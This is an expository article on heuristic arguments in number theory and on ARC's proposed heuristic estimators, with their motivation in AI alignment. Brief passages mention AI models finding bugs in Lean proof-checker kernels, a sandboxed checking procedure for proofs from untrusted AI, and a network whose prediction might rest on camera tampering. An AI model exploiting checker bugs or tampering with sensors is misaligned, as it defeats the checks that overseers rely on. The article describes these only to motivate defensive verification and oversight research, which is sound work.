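# Heuristic arguments as machine-checkable evidence for claims that lack proofs

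## What is a heuristic argument, and which claims need one?

A heuristic argument is reasoning that works like a mathematical proof but fills its gaps with default assumptions. Its conclusion is a best estimate, which a further argument can overturn. The main default assumption is that two quantities are independent unless a connection between them is known. Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned this way without exact rules. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has been looking for such rules and for a program that could apply them. The program would take in heuristic arguments and return an estimate, as a proof checker takes in a proof and reports whether it is valid. If it worked, it might also decide between two AI systems that argue opposite sides of a question no available proof can settle.

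### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is an efficient program that takes a statement in a formal language and a proposed proof or disproof of it. It outputs "true" if the text is a valid proof, "false" if it is a valid disproof, and a question mark if it is neither. A question mark leaves open whether the statement is true.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. Every proof has to pass through a small program, the kernel, which tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The test doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so it works equally well on proofs from an AI system that nobody trusts.

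In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean. No mathematician could have read that in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it the next day on four grounds: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is that exact statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

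Readers must still trust a few parts of the process, but they can inspect them. Lean's reference manual gives a procedure for high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI". A person writes the statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, replays it outside the sandbox with the kernel or an external checker, and compares the theorem with the trusted statement. The checker can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and its rivals. Breitner responded by writing a formally verified checker. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

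### The twin primes

The checker's output stays a question mark for any statement that nobody has proved or disproved, however good the reasons for believing it. The standard example is the twin prime conjecture, which is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13.

Mathematicians have made indirect progress towards a proof by bounding the gaps between primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie at most 70,000,000 apart, and others soon cut the figure to 246. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it to 240. AI-assisted work lowered it further within days. Han Yangmei (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* bounds of 212 from Axiom Math, 188 from Anthropic and 186 from Weijie Su of OpenAI. Su told Han that a proof of the conjecture was still far off, because a structural obstacle called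 the parity barrier stops these methods before the gap reaches two. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) likewise describes the information needed to get past that barrier as "well beyond our reach". The American Institute of Mathematics lists the conjecture among problems that mathematicians generally view as out of reach of current methods. Other judgements of that sort have proved wrong in 2026, but the twin prime conjecture remains unproved.

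The case for believing the conjecture, however, takes a few lines. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), the paper that opened ARC's programme, sets it out, following an earlier presentation by the mathematician Terence Tao.

Pick a whole number x at random between 1 and N. By the prime number theorem, which is a proved result, x is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same goes for x + 2. What nobody can calculate is the probability that both are prime at once. Here the argument makes its one leap. Knowing nothing about how the two events are related, it multiplies their probabilities:

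P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)².

There are N numbers up to N, so the estimate is N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs in that range. When N is one million, ln N is about 13.8 and the formula gives roughly 5,200 pairs.

This assumption is called the presumption of independence, and it has a more general form. The expected value of a quantity X, written E[X], is its average over all possible cases, weighted by probability. Let X equal 1 when x is prime and 0 otherwise, and let Y do the same for x + 2. Then XY equals 1 exactly when x and x + 2 are both prime, and the assumption becomes E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. In this form, it can be made about any two quantities, not only ones involving primes.

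The estimate N/(ln N)² grows without limit as N grows. If we use the presumption again and treat the candidate pairs as independent events, infinitely many of them occur with probability 1, which agrees with the conjecture.

### Correcting the estimate, and overturning it

The estimate N/(ln N)² is somewhat too low, because whether x is prime affects how likely x + 2 is to be prime. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be (2/3)², or 4/9. The true chance is 1/3, because x has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and for any odd prime p it is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

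Multiplying all these factors together gives about 1.32, which raises the estimate for one million to about 6,900 pairs. The true count is 8,169. Most of the shortfall comes from using the density of primes near N for all the smaller numbers too, even though primes are more common among them. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large N. The conjecture agrees with the numerical data, and Christiano and his co-authors expect it to be extremely difficult to prove.

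The original reasoning gives a false conclusion for pairs (x, x + 1). Each number is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the presumption of independence gives N/(ln N)² prime pairs, and the conclusion is again that infinitely many exist with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only prime pair is 2 and 3. The correction factor for divisibility by 2 is 2 for twin primes and 0 for these pairs.

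Christiano and colleagues use the comparison to separate two kinds of uncertainty, one of which is chance. The uncorrected formula predicts about 1.2 twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, so finding none or three would not be surprising. There are four. If pairs fell at random at the predicted rate, four or more would turn up about 3% of the time. The 30% correction raises the expected number to about 1.6 and the chance of four or more to about 7%, so part of what looked like luck was a connection that the first estimate had ignored.

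The other kind is defeasibility, the possibility that someone notices a connection that completely changes the estimate. The probabilities in a heuristic argument don't account for this. The argument about consecutive numbers assigned probability 1 to a false claim, even though its arithmetic was correct. So a "100%" from a heuristic argument doesn't guarantee that a claim is true the way a "true" from a proof checker does. As N grows, chance fluctuations become small relative to the total, but an overlooked connection can still spoil the estimate at every N, and the only remedy is to look for connections.

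This also explains why heuristic estimates are so much easier to find than proofs. An estimate only has to account for the connections people have found so far, while a proof has to rule out every undiscovered one.

### Pool tables and hash functions

Far more numerous than open conjectures are unproven claims about how some system behaves on average. The same 2022 paper gives the example of a frictionless pool table measuring one metre by two. Fifteen perfectly elastic balls, each one centimetre in radius, start at random positions in the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. What is the probability that most of them are in the left half after 20 seconds?

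The state of the table is a list of 60 numbers, two for position and two for velocity for each ball. The starting distribution over those numbers is simple, but collisions soon make it too complicated to write down. If we assume that the balls are independent of one another, we only need to follow one distribution over four numbers, for a single typical ball, and update it in small time steps. The ball moves, bounces off the walls, and at each moment has a calculable chance of hitting another ball whose position and velocity follow the same distribution. By 20 seconds, the chance that the ball is on the left is extremely close to one half. Assuming independence again gives a 50% chance that a majority of the fifteen balls are on the left. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of balls, so the same method would work for 10²⁰ molecules of gas.

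This argument can also be defeated. If all the balls start out moving almost exactly parallel to the dividing line, far enough apart to miss one another, they stay on the left and never collide. The probability of this happening for t seconds shrinks like 1/t¹⁵, a factor of 1/t for each ball. The leftward bias in the independent estimate shrinks exponentially, which is much faster, so over long times most of the true bias comes from the case the estimate ignores. At 20 seconds this hardly matters. But a proof of the estimate would have to rule out every such pattern, including ones far stranger than parallel motion. Christiano and his co-authors point out that such an estimate would fail badly for a physical system that gives rise to complex life. A proof that it is accurate would therefore have to show, in effect, that life is rare in the system.

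Logical systems raise the same difficulty. A circuit is a fixed sequence of elementary operations, such as AND and OR, that turns input bits into output bits. SHA-256, a function cryptographers use to scramble data, is a complicated circuit with 256 output bits. Is there a 256-bit input for which every output bit is zero? If the inputs to each operation are independent, the output bits behave like fair coin flips, and any one input gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one gives all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The question has a definite answer, but trying inputs at random would take far too long to find it. 63% is the best guess of someone who knows of no relevant structure in the circuit.

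### Neural networks

A neural network is also a long calculation that turns an input into an output through many multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. It differs from an ordinary program in that a training process, not a programmer, chooses the numbers used in the multiplications, called weights. A large network has billions of weights. Once the weights and the frequency of each input are specified, the probability that the output has some property is a definite mathematical quantity, just as the probability that a circuit outputs 1 is.

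In principle, it is always possible to prove the value of such a quantity by running the network on every possible input and counting. For prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes about 10⁴⁷⁰ runs. A shorter proof has to use an argument about the weights instead of checking every case, and its conclusion is usually weaker.

Work on "compact proofs" has measured this trade-off. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as writing a verifier program that takes a network and an explanation of how it works, and returns a worst-case lower bound on the network's accuracy. Researchers want the bound to be tight and the proof to need little computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in the toy task of picking the largest of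 several numbers. The results were encouraging in this small setting. A better understanding of the network gave shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle for Gross and his co-authors was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation of a network is never exact, and the parts it leaves out look like noise. Suppose a step of the calculation adds 10,000 of these leftovers, each of size 0.01 and unknown sign. A proof has to cover the case in which they all have the same sign, for a total error of 100. If the signs are independent, the total will typically be about 1. The networks they studied had a single layer, and each further layer can multiply the overestimate until the proved bound is useless, even though the explanation was nearly right. They suggest that future work might relax worst-case guarantees to "typical-case heuristic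 guarantees", which is close to what ARC had proposed two years earlier.

### Why an AI safety group wants this

ARC works on what it calls intent alignment, which means building AI whose aims match the wishes of the people who run it. It looks for methods that would keep working as systems become more capable, and it makes pessimistic assumptions wherever the answer depends on unknown facts about future systems. Developers now learn how a network behaves mainly by running it on many examples. Christiano, Neyman and Xu argue that this method works poorly for very rare failures, situations unlike the test examples, and correct answers that the network reached for the wrong reason.

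Two proposed uses of heuristic arguments about networks are estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure too rare to appear in any test, and distinguishing identical outputs that have different causes. For example, a network might predict that a camera will show a smiling person either because someone in the room will be smiling or because someone will have tampered with the camera. An argument that traces how the prediction arises might reveal which reason applies.

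In its research overview, ARC calls proof "too strict of a standard to be feasible" for these purposes. The main alternative is interpretability, which tries to make a network's workings understandable to people. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022), a summary from outside the group, places heuristic arguments between the two. A machine should be able to check them, as it checks proofs, without any human having to understand them. They might be much easier to find than proofs because they don't have to guarantee their conclusions.

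People still disagree about whether heuristic arguments should be built on independence assumptions. A reader of the overview objected that ARC had based an ambitious plan on heuristic explanations with only loose arguments in support, and that independence assumptions might not be able to describe the structure in trained networks. The reader asked, for example, what independence assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that classifies images, and noted that nobody had offered even a guess. ARC conceded that its reply did not fully rebut the central concern. It defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, and described independence assumptions as "a reasonable best guess" that it should not be too attached to.

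## How often have heuristic arguments in mathematics turned out right?

Heuristic arguments have no proper success rate, because mathematicians rarely write down their predictions in advance and score them later. The evidence comes from well-known cases in which a proof eventually settled the question, and the heuristic answer was right in most of them. The failures show what sort of connection mathematicians tend to miss when they rely on the presumption of independence.

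### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1971, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam replaced the perfect nth powers with a random set of similar density and proved that the analogous statement is almost surely true. Andrew Wiles published the proof of the theorem in 1995. Christiano and colleagues work through a version of Erdős and Ulam's argument with numbers.

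Let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left, so that b is at most a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies above aⁿ and no higher than 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of these have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b. About (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are perfect nth powers, because c has to lie between a and 2^(1/n) times a. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for this value of a is

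aⁿ × (a/aⁿ) × ((2^(1/n) − 1)a/aⁿ) = (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

When we sum this estimate over all a, the terms for n = 2 don't shrink, so there should be infinitely many solutions. For n = 3 they shrink like 1/a, so the total still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. From n = 4 onwards the total is finite and small. If we treat different values of a as independent, these totals give a 100% probability of at least one solution for n = 2 and n = 3, 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all higher exponents together.

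The 2.8% estimate includes about half a percentage point for a = 6, which can be removed because the only fourth power in the range for a = 6 is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another solution, so only values of a and b without a common factor need to be counted, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two adjustments for how fourth powers are distributed raise it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of small cases then gives 99.99% confidence that no exponent above 3 has a solution, as Wiles proved.

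For n = 3 the argument fails. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and there are none. That alone would not be alarming, since the estimate allows about a 5% chance of it. The real trouble is an identity. Write A for a³ and B for b³. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = (3abc(A² + AB + B²))³.

So any solution generates a much larger one. (If one of the cubes on the left is negative, we move it to the other side.) A more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0. The heuristic argument treated each new a as a fresh chance of success, but whether any solution exists depends on the first few values of a. Mathematicians knew this centuries before Wiles. The identity is not obvious, though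 it is far easier to find than his proof.

Euler proposed in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. Here the count goes as follows. If a is the largest number on the left, there are about a² choices for b and c. Fourth powers near a⁴ are about 4a³ apart, so the chance that a given sum hits one is roughly 1/a³. That leaves an expected number of solutions proportional to 1/a, as with cubes, and again the total grows without limit, very slowly. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest:

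95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Euler was wrong, as the heuristic argument had predicted. Two centuries without a counterexample had been weak evidence for his claim, since the argument implies that solutions are rare. But the count has the same form for Fermat's cubes, where it gives the wrong answer, so counting alone can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Christiano and his co-authors regard the cubic case as unusual, and think the simple argument is typically correct when it predicts a few solutions.

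### The Riemann hypothesis and the Mertens conjecture

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if any prime divides n more than once. Otherwise it is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on M(x), the sum of the Möbius function μ(n) over n ≤ x: for every ε > 0, |M(x)| eventually stays below x^(1/2 + ε). Arnaud Denjoy gave a heuristic argument for this bound in 1931. When μ(n) is nonzero, it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and there is no obvious link between the number of prime factors of n and the number for n + 1. If we presume that the signs are independent, M(x) is a random walk, the running total of coin flips. About 61% of whole numbers have a nonzero μ, so after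 x numbers the walk is typically about √(0.61x), or 0.78√x, from zero. Such a walk eventually stays within the bound with probability 1.

In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured the stronger claim that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. The random walk model predicts that this conjecture is false, because a walk of coin flips eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √x. Its largest excursions grow like √(x ln ln x), and ln ln x has no upper limit, though it is only 3.6 when x is 10¹⁶.

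Both predictions came true. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 by showing that M(x) is greater than 1.06√x for some x and less than −1.009√x for others, though their proof didn't produce a specific x. Alpöge's AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed the other prediction. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof in November 2026.

The numerical data wrongly suggest that the Mertens conjecture is true. Computers have since checked every x up to 10¹⁶, and for x above 32 in that range, |M(x)| stays below 0.571√x. The same data count against the random walk as a detailed model, because a walk of coin flips would almost certainly have crossed √x long before 10¹⁶. M(x) swings much less than that, so the presumption of independence gives a poor estimate of its size, but it gives the right exponent, which is all the Riemann hypothesis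 is about.

For now, the random walk is an easier way than the proof to see why the hypothesis should be true. Four days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that experts could make no sense of Alpöge's outline of the ideas. One wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

### Primes in short intervals

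Harald Cramér's 1936 model treats the primes as a random set that includes each whole number x above 2 with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. A statement that holds for such a set with high probability is likely to hold for the primes. Mathematicians often use the model, with corrections like those needed for twin primes.

Cramér's random model of the primes predicts that, for any fixed λ above 2, the number of primes between x and x + (ln x)^λ, divided by (ln x)^(λ−1), approaches 1 as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false. For every λ above 1, infinitely many of these intervals contain at least a fixed percentage more primes than (ln x)^(λ−1), and infinitely many contain at least a fixed percentage fewer.

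Small primes cause the problem. If we cross out all multiples of the primes up to about ln x, the numbers left include every larger prime. The share of numbers left is predictable over a long interval, but over an interval whose length is only a power of ln x, it can differ from the average by a constant factor, and Maier showed how to find intervals where it does. The correction therefore depends on where the interval is, unlike in the twin prime estimate, which needs a single correction factor that works everywhere.

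A simpler calculation has a related flaw. A number near x is prime if no prime up to √x divides it. Treating these divisibility conditions as independent gives a density of about 1.12/ln x, which is 12% too high, however large x becomes. Cramér's model also implies that the largest gaps between primes near x are about (ln x)² long, but Andrew Granville argued in 1995 that some should be longer by at least the same factor of 1.12.

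Christiano and his co-authors note that mathematicians usually trust the model only for "global" questions, and decide informally which questions count as global. Before Maier's theorem, the model seemed safe to use on intervals of this length. This is a problem for anyone who wants a program to apply such models, because the program would need a rule for when to stop trusting them, and in this case mathematicians learned the limit from a proof.

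### Ranks of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation in two unknowns, usually written y² = x³ + Ax + B. Fermat's equation for cubes can be rewritten in this form. Two rational solutions can be combined to give a third, and the rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Mathematicians have long asked whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

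In *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* (2016), Park, Poonen and colleagues argue that the ranks of elliptic curves over the rational numbers are bounded. They model each curve with a random matrix of whole numbers and use the dimension of its kernel, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero, to stand for the rank. Curves with larger coefficients are allowed matrices with larger entries, which makes a large kernel less likely. If H measures the size of the coefficients, the model gives about H^((21−r)/24) curves up to size H with rank at least r. The exponent is zero at r = 21 and negative above it, so the model predicts that only finitely many curves have rank above 21. Poonen's survey, *Heuristics for the arithmetic of elliptic curves* (2017), mentions an earlier heuristic argument by Granville that also suggests 21.

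In 2026 the record rank rose well beyond that. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Anthropic's model Claude had beaten the existing record within days. By October, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li held the record. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page in Andrej Dujella's tables of rank records, gives their curve with 32 independent solutions. According to a post by the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026), it is the only known curve of that rank, and the rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

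This is consistent with the heuristic argument, which predicts that only finitely many curves have rank above 21. The argument doesn't rule out any particular curve of any rank, and if it is right, the largest rank that occurs is the largest among those exceptions. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, ten years before the argument appeared. An infinite family of curves with rank 22 or more would disprove the prediction. The best infinite family in Poonen's survey, also due to Elkies, had rank at least 19.

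So no finite search can refute or confirm the prediction. There is some reason for caution, because ranks are known to be unbounded for elliptic curves over function fields, a close analogue in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The curves that show this have special structure, and someone may yet find a comparable structure over the rational numbers.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

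In October 2026, computer scientists gave up a widely held belief called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three variables or their negations can be made true. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best earlier algorithms took around 1.31ⁿ. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

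The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) says that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm solves it in about 2^(O(n ln ln n/√(ln n))) steps, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The factor that multiplies n shrinks to zero, so no fixed c works. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) gave a simpler one a month later.

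William Gasarch gave two reasons for believing the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He wrote them down about two years before the refutation and published them afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which he said was not mathematical evidence. The other was his own opinion. He contrasted this with the case for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. That case is supported by the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that a fast algorithm for logical formulas like these would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Gasarch wished for a similar theorem to support the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but doubted that one was possible.

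Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had provided a partial substitute by showing that a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would speed up a family of other problems, including graph colouring. But this result mainly pools the evidence from failed attempts to solve these problems faster, and doesn't estimate anything from the structure of 3-SAT.

Failed attempts were also poor evidence in this case. If the constant hidden in the big-O term were 1, the factor multiplying n would be about 0.7 for a million variables and would fall to 0.1 only when n had about 3,500 digits. No experiment on formulas of realistic size could therefore have pointed to the correct answer.

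Gasarch had given the same kind of reasons for two other conjectures, both of which were disproved that month. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but Anthropic found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992. The other was that finding all the shortest paths in a network of n points takes about n³ steps, but a new algorithm takes n^2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers.

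The Exponential Time Hypothesis should therefore not be counted as a failure of the presumption of independence, though the two are somewhat related. The failed attempts rested on a belief that 3-SAT has no structure that a much faster algorithm could exploit, and heuristic arguments rely on similar judgements whenever they assume that no further connection exists. A heuristic argument also includes an explicit calculation, so a critic can identify the assumption that fails.

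### A survey of open problems

The nearest thing to an overall figure comes from Christiano and colleagues, but it measures how many open conjectures have a convincing heuristic argument, not how often such arguments turn out right. They randomly sampled the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument that would convince them for more than 75% of the conjectures. About 30% of the conjectures follow from Cramér's model, and about 6% from counting arguments like the one for Fermat's equation. Most of the rest of the 75% need an argument specific to the conjecture. Christiano and colleagues guessed that an expert in number theory could get above 90%.

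The figure measures only how often such arguments are available, because nobody knew the answers needed to check how often they are right. The people looking for the arguments also knew which conclusion each one was supposed to reach. Christiano and his co-authors warn against taking the estimates too seriously, partly because without formal rules they couldn't check how easily someone could construct an equally convincing argument for a false statement.

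The list is also a biased sample. A statement often becomes a famous conjecture because a heuristic argument already supports it, which would partly explain a high percentage. Problems also leave the list once someone solves them. The list could never have included Fermat's equation for cubes, where the simple argument fails badly, because Euler settled that case in the eighteenth century. A fairer test would be to choose a set of open statements, record the heuristic estimate for each, and wait for the proofs. The wait might be short, since AI systems are now settling open problems by the hundred.

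## What must a program do to weigh heuristic arguments?

The program must estimate a quantity from any set of arguments, even an empty one, and its estimates of related quantities must be consistent. ARC has proposed several rules for these estimates since 2022. In its 2022 and 2024 papers, ARC found no program that satisfies all of them, and some desirable combinations are probably impossible for any program fast enough to be useful.

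### From verdicts to estimates

We can write a proof checker's verdict as V(φ, π), where φ is the formal statement and π the proposed proof. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy. It takes a formal expression X, which stands for some number, along with any number of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess:

Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

The tilde distinguishes this guess from E[X], the true average. When the question is whether a statement is true, X equals 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false, so the guess serves as a probability. The estimator has to be efficient, as a proof checker is, and it only evaluates arguments it is given.

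A proof checker needs only one valid proof to settle a question, but an estimator has to combine heuristic arguments because none of them is conclusive. If Alice gives a reason to think φ is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to take both into account. For the number of twin primes up to N, π₁ might be the argument that leads to N/(ln N)², and π₂ and π₃ the corrections for divisibility by 2 and by 3.

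The estimator also needs a default probability for statements it has no arguments about, since it must always give an estimate. A crude default is to multiply the probabilities of the parts of a statement joined by "and". But a claim about all whole numbers joins infinitely many parts, one for each number, so almost every such claim would have a probability of zero until someone supplied an argument for it.

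*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the desired behaviour with the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, …, √120. Without any calculations, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate should become 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 should bring it back to 90, and once the estimator has all twenty proofs, its estimate should be 78, the correct sum. The estimator never computes a square root itself. It isn't even required to return 4 for 2 × 2 unless it is given an argument that does the multiplication.

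### Six properties

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. In the table, Π stands for any list of arguments.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | Ẽ(c, Π) = c for any constant c |
| Linearity | Ẽ(aX + bY, Π) = aẼ(X, Π) + bẼ(Y, Π) for any constants a and b |
| Respect for proofs | For every proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument π* such that Ẽ(X, π*, Π) ≥ 0 for every Π |
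| Indifference to irrelevant arguments | Ẽ(X, π*, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π) if π* has no bearing on X |
| Invariance to repetition and order | Ẽ(X, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π′) if Π and Π′ contain the same arguments |
| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(XY, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π)Ẽ(Y, Π) if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related |

Respect for proofs makes the estimator a generalisation of a proof checker. Together with the rules for constants and linearity, it means that a proof that X lies between two bounds can keep the estimate between them, whatever other arguments the estimator is given. A proof that X = Y can likewise force the estimates of X and Y to be equal, since it shows that X − Y and Y − X are both at least zero. These properties don't require every argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can by chance move it further from the true value.

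Two of the properties are still informal, because nobody has defined when an argument has no bearing on a quantity or what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related. Some cases are clear, though. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when ten intermediate values are all 1, each value is 1 half the time, and the values appear unrelated. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should be 2⁻¹⁰. If a further argument proves that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should double to about 2⁻⁹.

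Partial information about how values are related is harder to handle. Suppose three values are each 1 half the time, and any two of them are both 1 with probability 0.4. The laws of probability then allow all three to be 1 with any probability from 0.3 to 0.4. Multiplying the three separate probabilities gives 0.125, which is outside that range. So the estimator needs a default that takes account of the pairs and still picks a number, and the same problem recurs with every larger group. Christiano and his co-authors think this is the main reason heuristic arguments are harder to formalise than proofs.

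### An estimator that obeys proofs and still fails

The same paper describes a deliberately bad estimator. Each argument must be a proof that X lies between two numbers. The program returns the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound. Its estimates always stay within the proved range and don't depend on the order of the arguments.

Let A and B be two quantities whose definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them except that each equals 0 or 1. A sensible guess for AB is 1/4, but the midpoint estimator returns 1/2 because the only proved bounds on AB are 0 and 1. For the same reason, it returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, whatever A and B are, so their sum is always 1, but the four estimates add up to 2.

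This breaks linearity, so whoever asks the question can change the answer by choosing how to ask it. Asking for the four products separately and adding the answers gives 2, while asking for their sum and supplying the short proof of its value gives 1.

### Testing whether an estimator accepts good arguments

An estimator might be consistent and still ignore every interesting argument, so Christiano and colleagues add an acceptance test. Take an informal argument that looks convincing and concludes that X is about μ. The estimator passes if someone can write the argument out as a formal π such that, for every set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ that includes π,

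Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ.

π must produce the estimate, and nothing an adversary adds to the list may change that estimate much. This test is meant for cases where a large revision would astonish experts. It would be too strict for heuristic arguments in general, which are supposed to be open to revision.

What counts as a large revision depends on the problem. For SHA-256, the earlier argument gave a 63% chance that some 256-bit input makes every output bit zero. Anybody can lower this probability slightly by running the function on one input and seeing that the output isn't all zeros. That removes one of the 2²⁵⁶ chances and lowers the probability by less than 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is harmless. A revision of 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, is still far too small to affect any bet, but reaching it by trying inputs would take more than 2¹²⁸ runs. Christiano and his co-authors would regard an argument that produced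 such a revision as a major development in cryptanalysis. If a short argument moves the estimate that far, a flaw in the estimator is the more likely explanation.

A reasonable-looking way of using proofs can easily introduce such a flaw by accident. Suppose a program uses Cramér's random model of the primes and, when given a proof, keeps only the random sets for which the proved fact holds. People could then derive almost any conclusion they like. Let ψ be a claim that holds for one random set in a thousand, and consider the statement "either ψ is true, or the primes below one million are 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 999,983". This statement is a theorem because its second half is true. But a random set has almost no chance of matching the real primes all the way to a million, so nearly every random set that satisfies the theorem does so by satisfying ψ. The program would raise the probability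 of ψ from 0.1% to near certainty because of a fact that has nothing to do with ψ.

A program could pass any fixed list of tests by storing the answers. The 2022 paper therefore proposes to judge estimators on examples their designers haven't seen, with a large private set planned for this purpose. The alternative is to require the estimator to be simple.

### Errors that the estimator could have predicted

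A forecaster who expects to raise her forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The 2024 paper applies this idea to estimators, and argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its simplest formal version is called iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a longer list Π, then

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

The inner expression is an ordinary calculation that runs the estimator on Y with the long list. The outer Ẽ estimates its result from the short list alone. In the square root example, an estimator given only π₁₀₁ should predict that its next estimate will be 90.5, the same as its current one. The next estimate is actually 90, but nothing in π₁₀₁ indicates that.

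A more demanding version, error orthogonality, says that the error should also be unrelated to the estimator's other estimates. For any lists Π₁ and Π₂ that are parts of Π,

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0.

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would be expected to improve the estimate of Y, so the estimator should already have added it.

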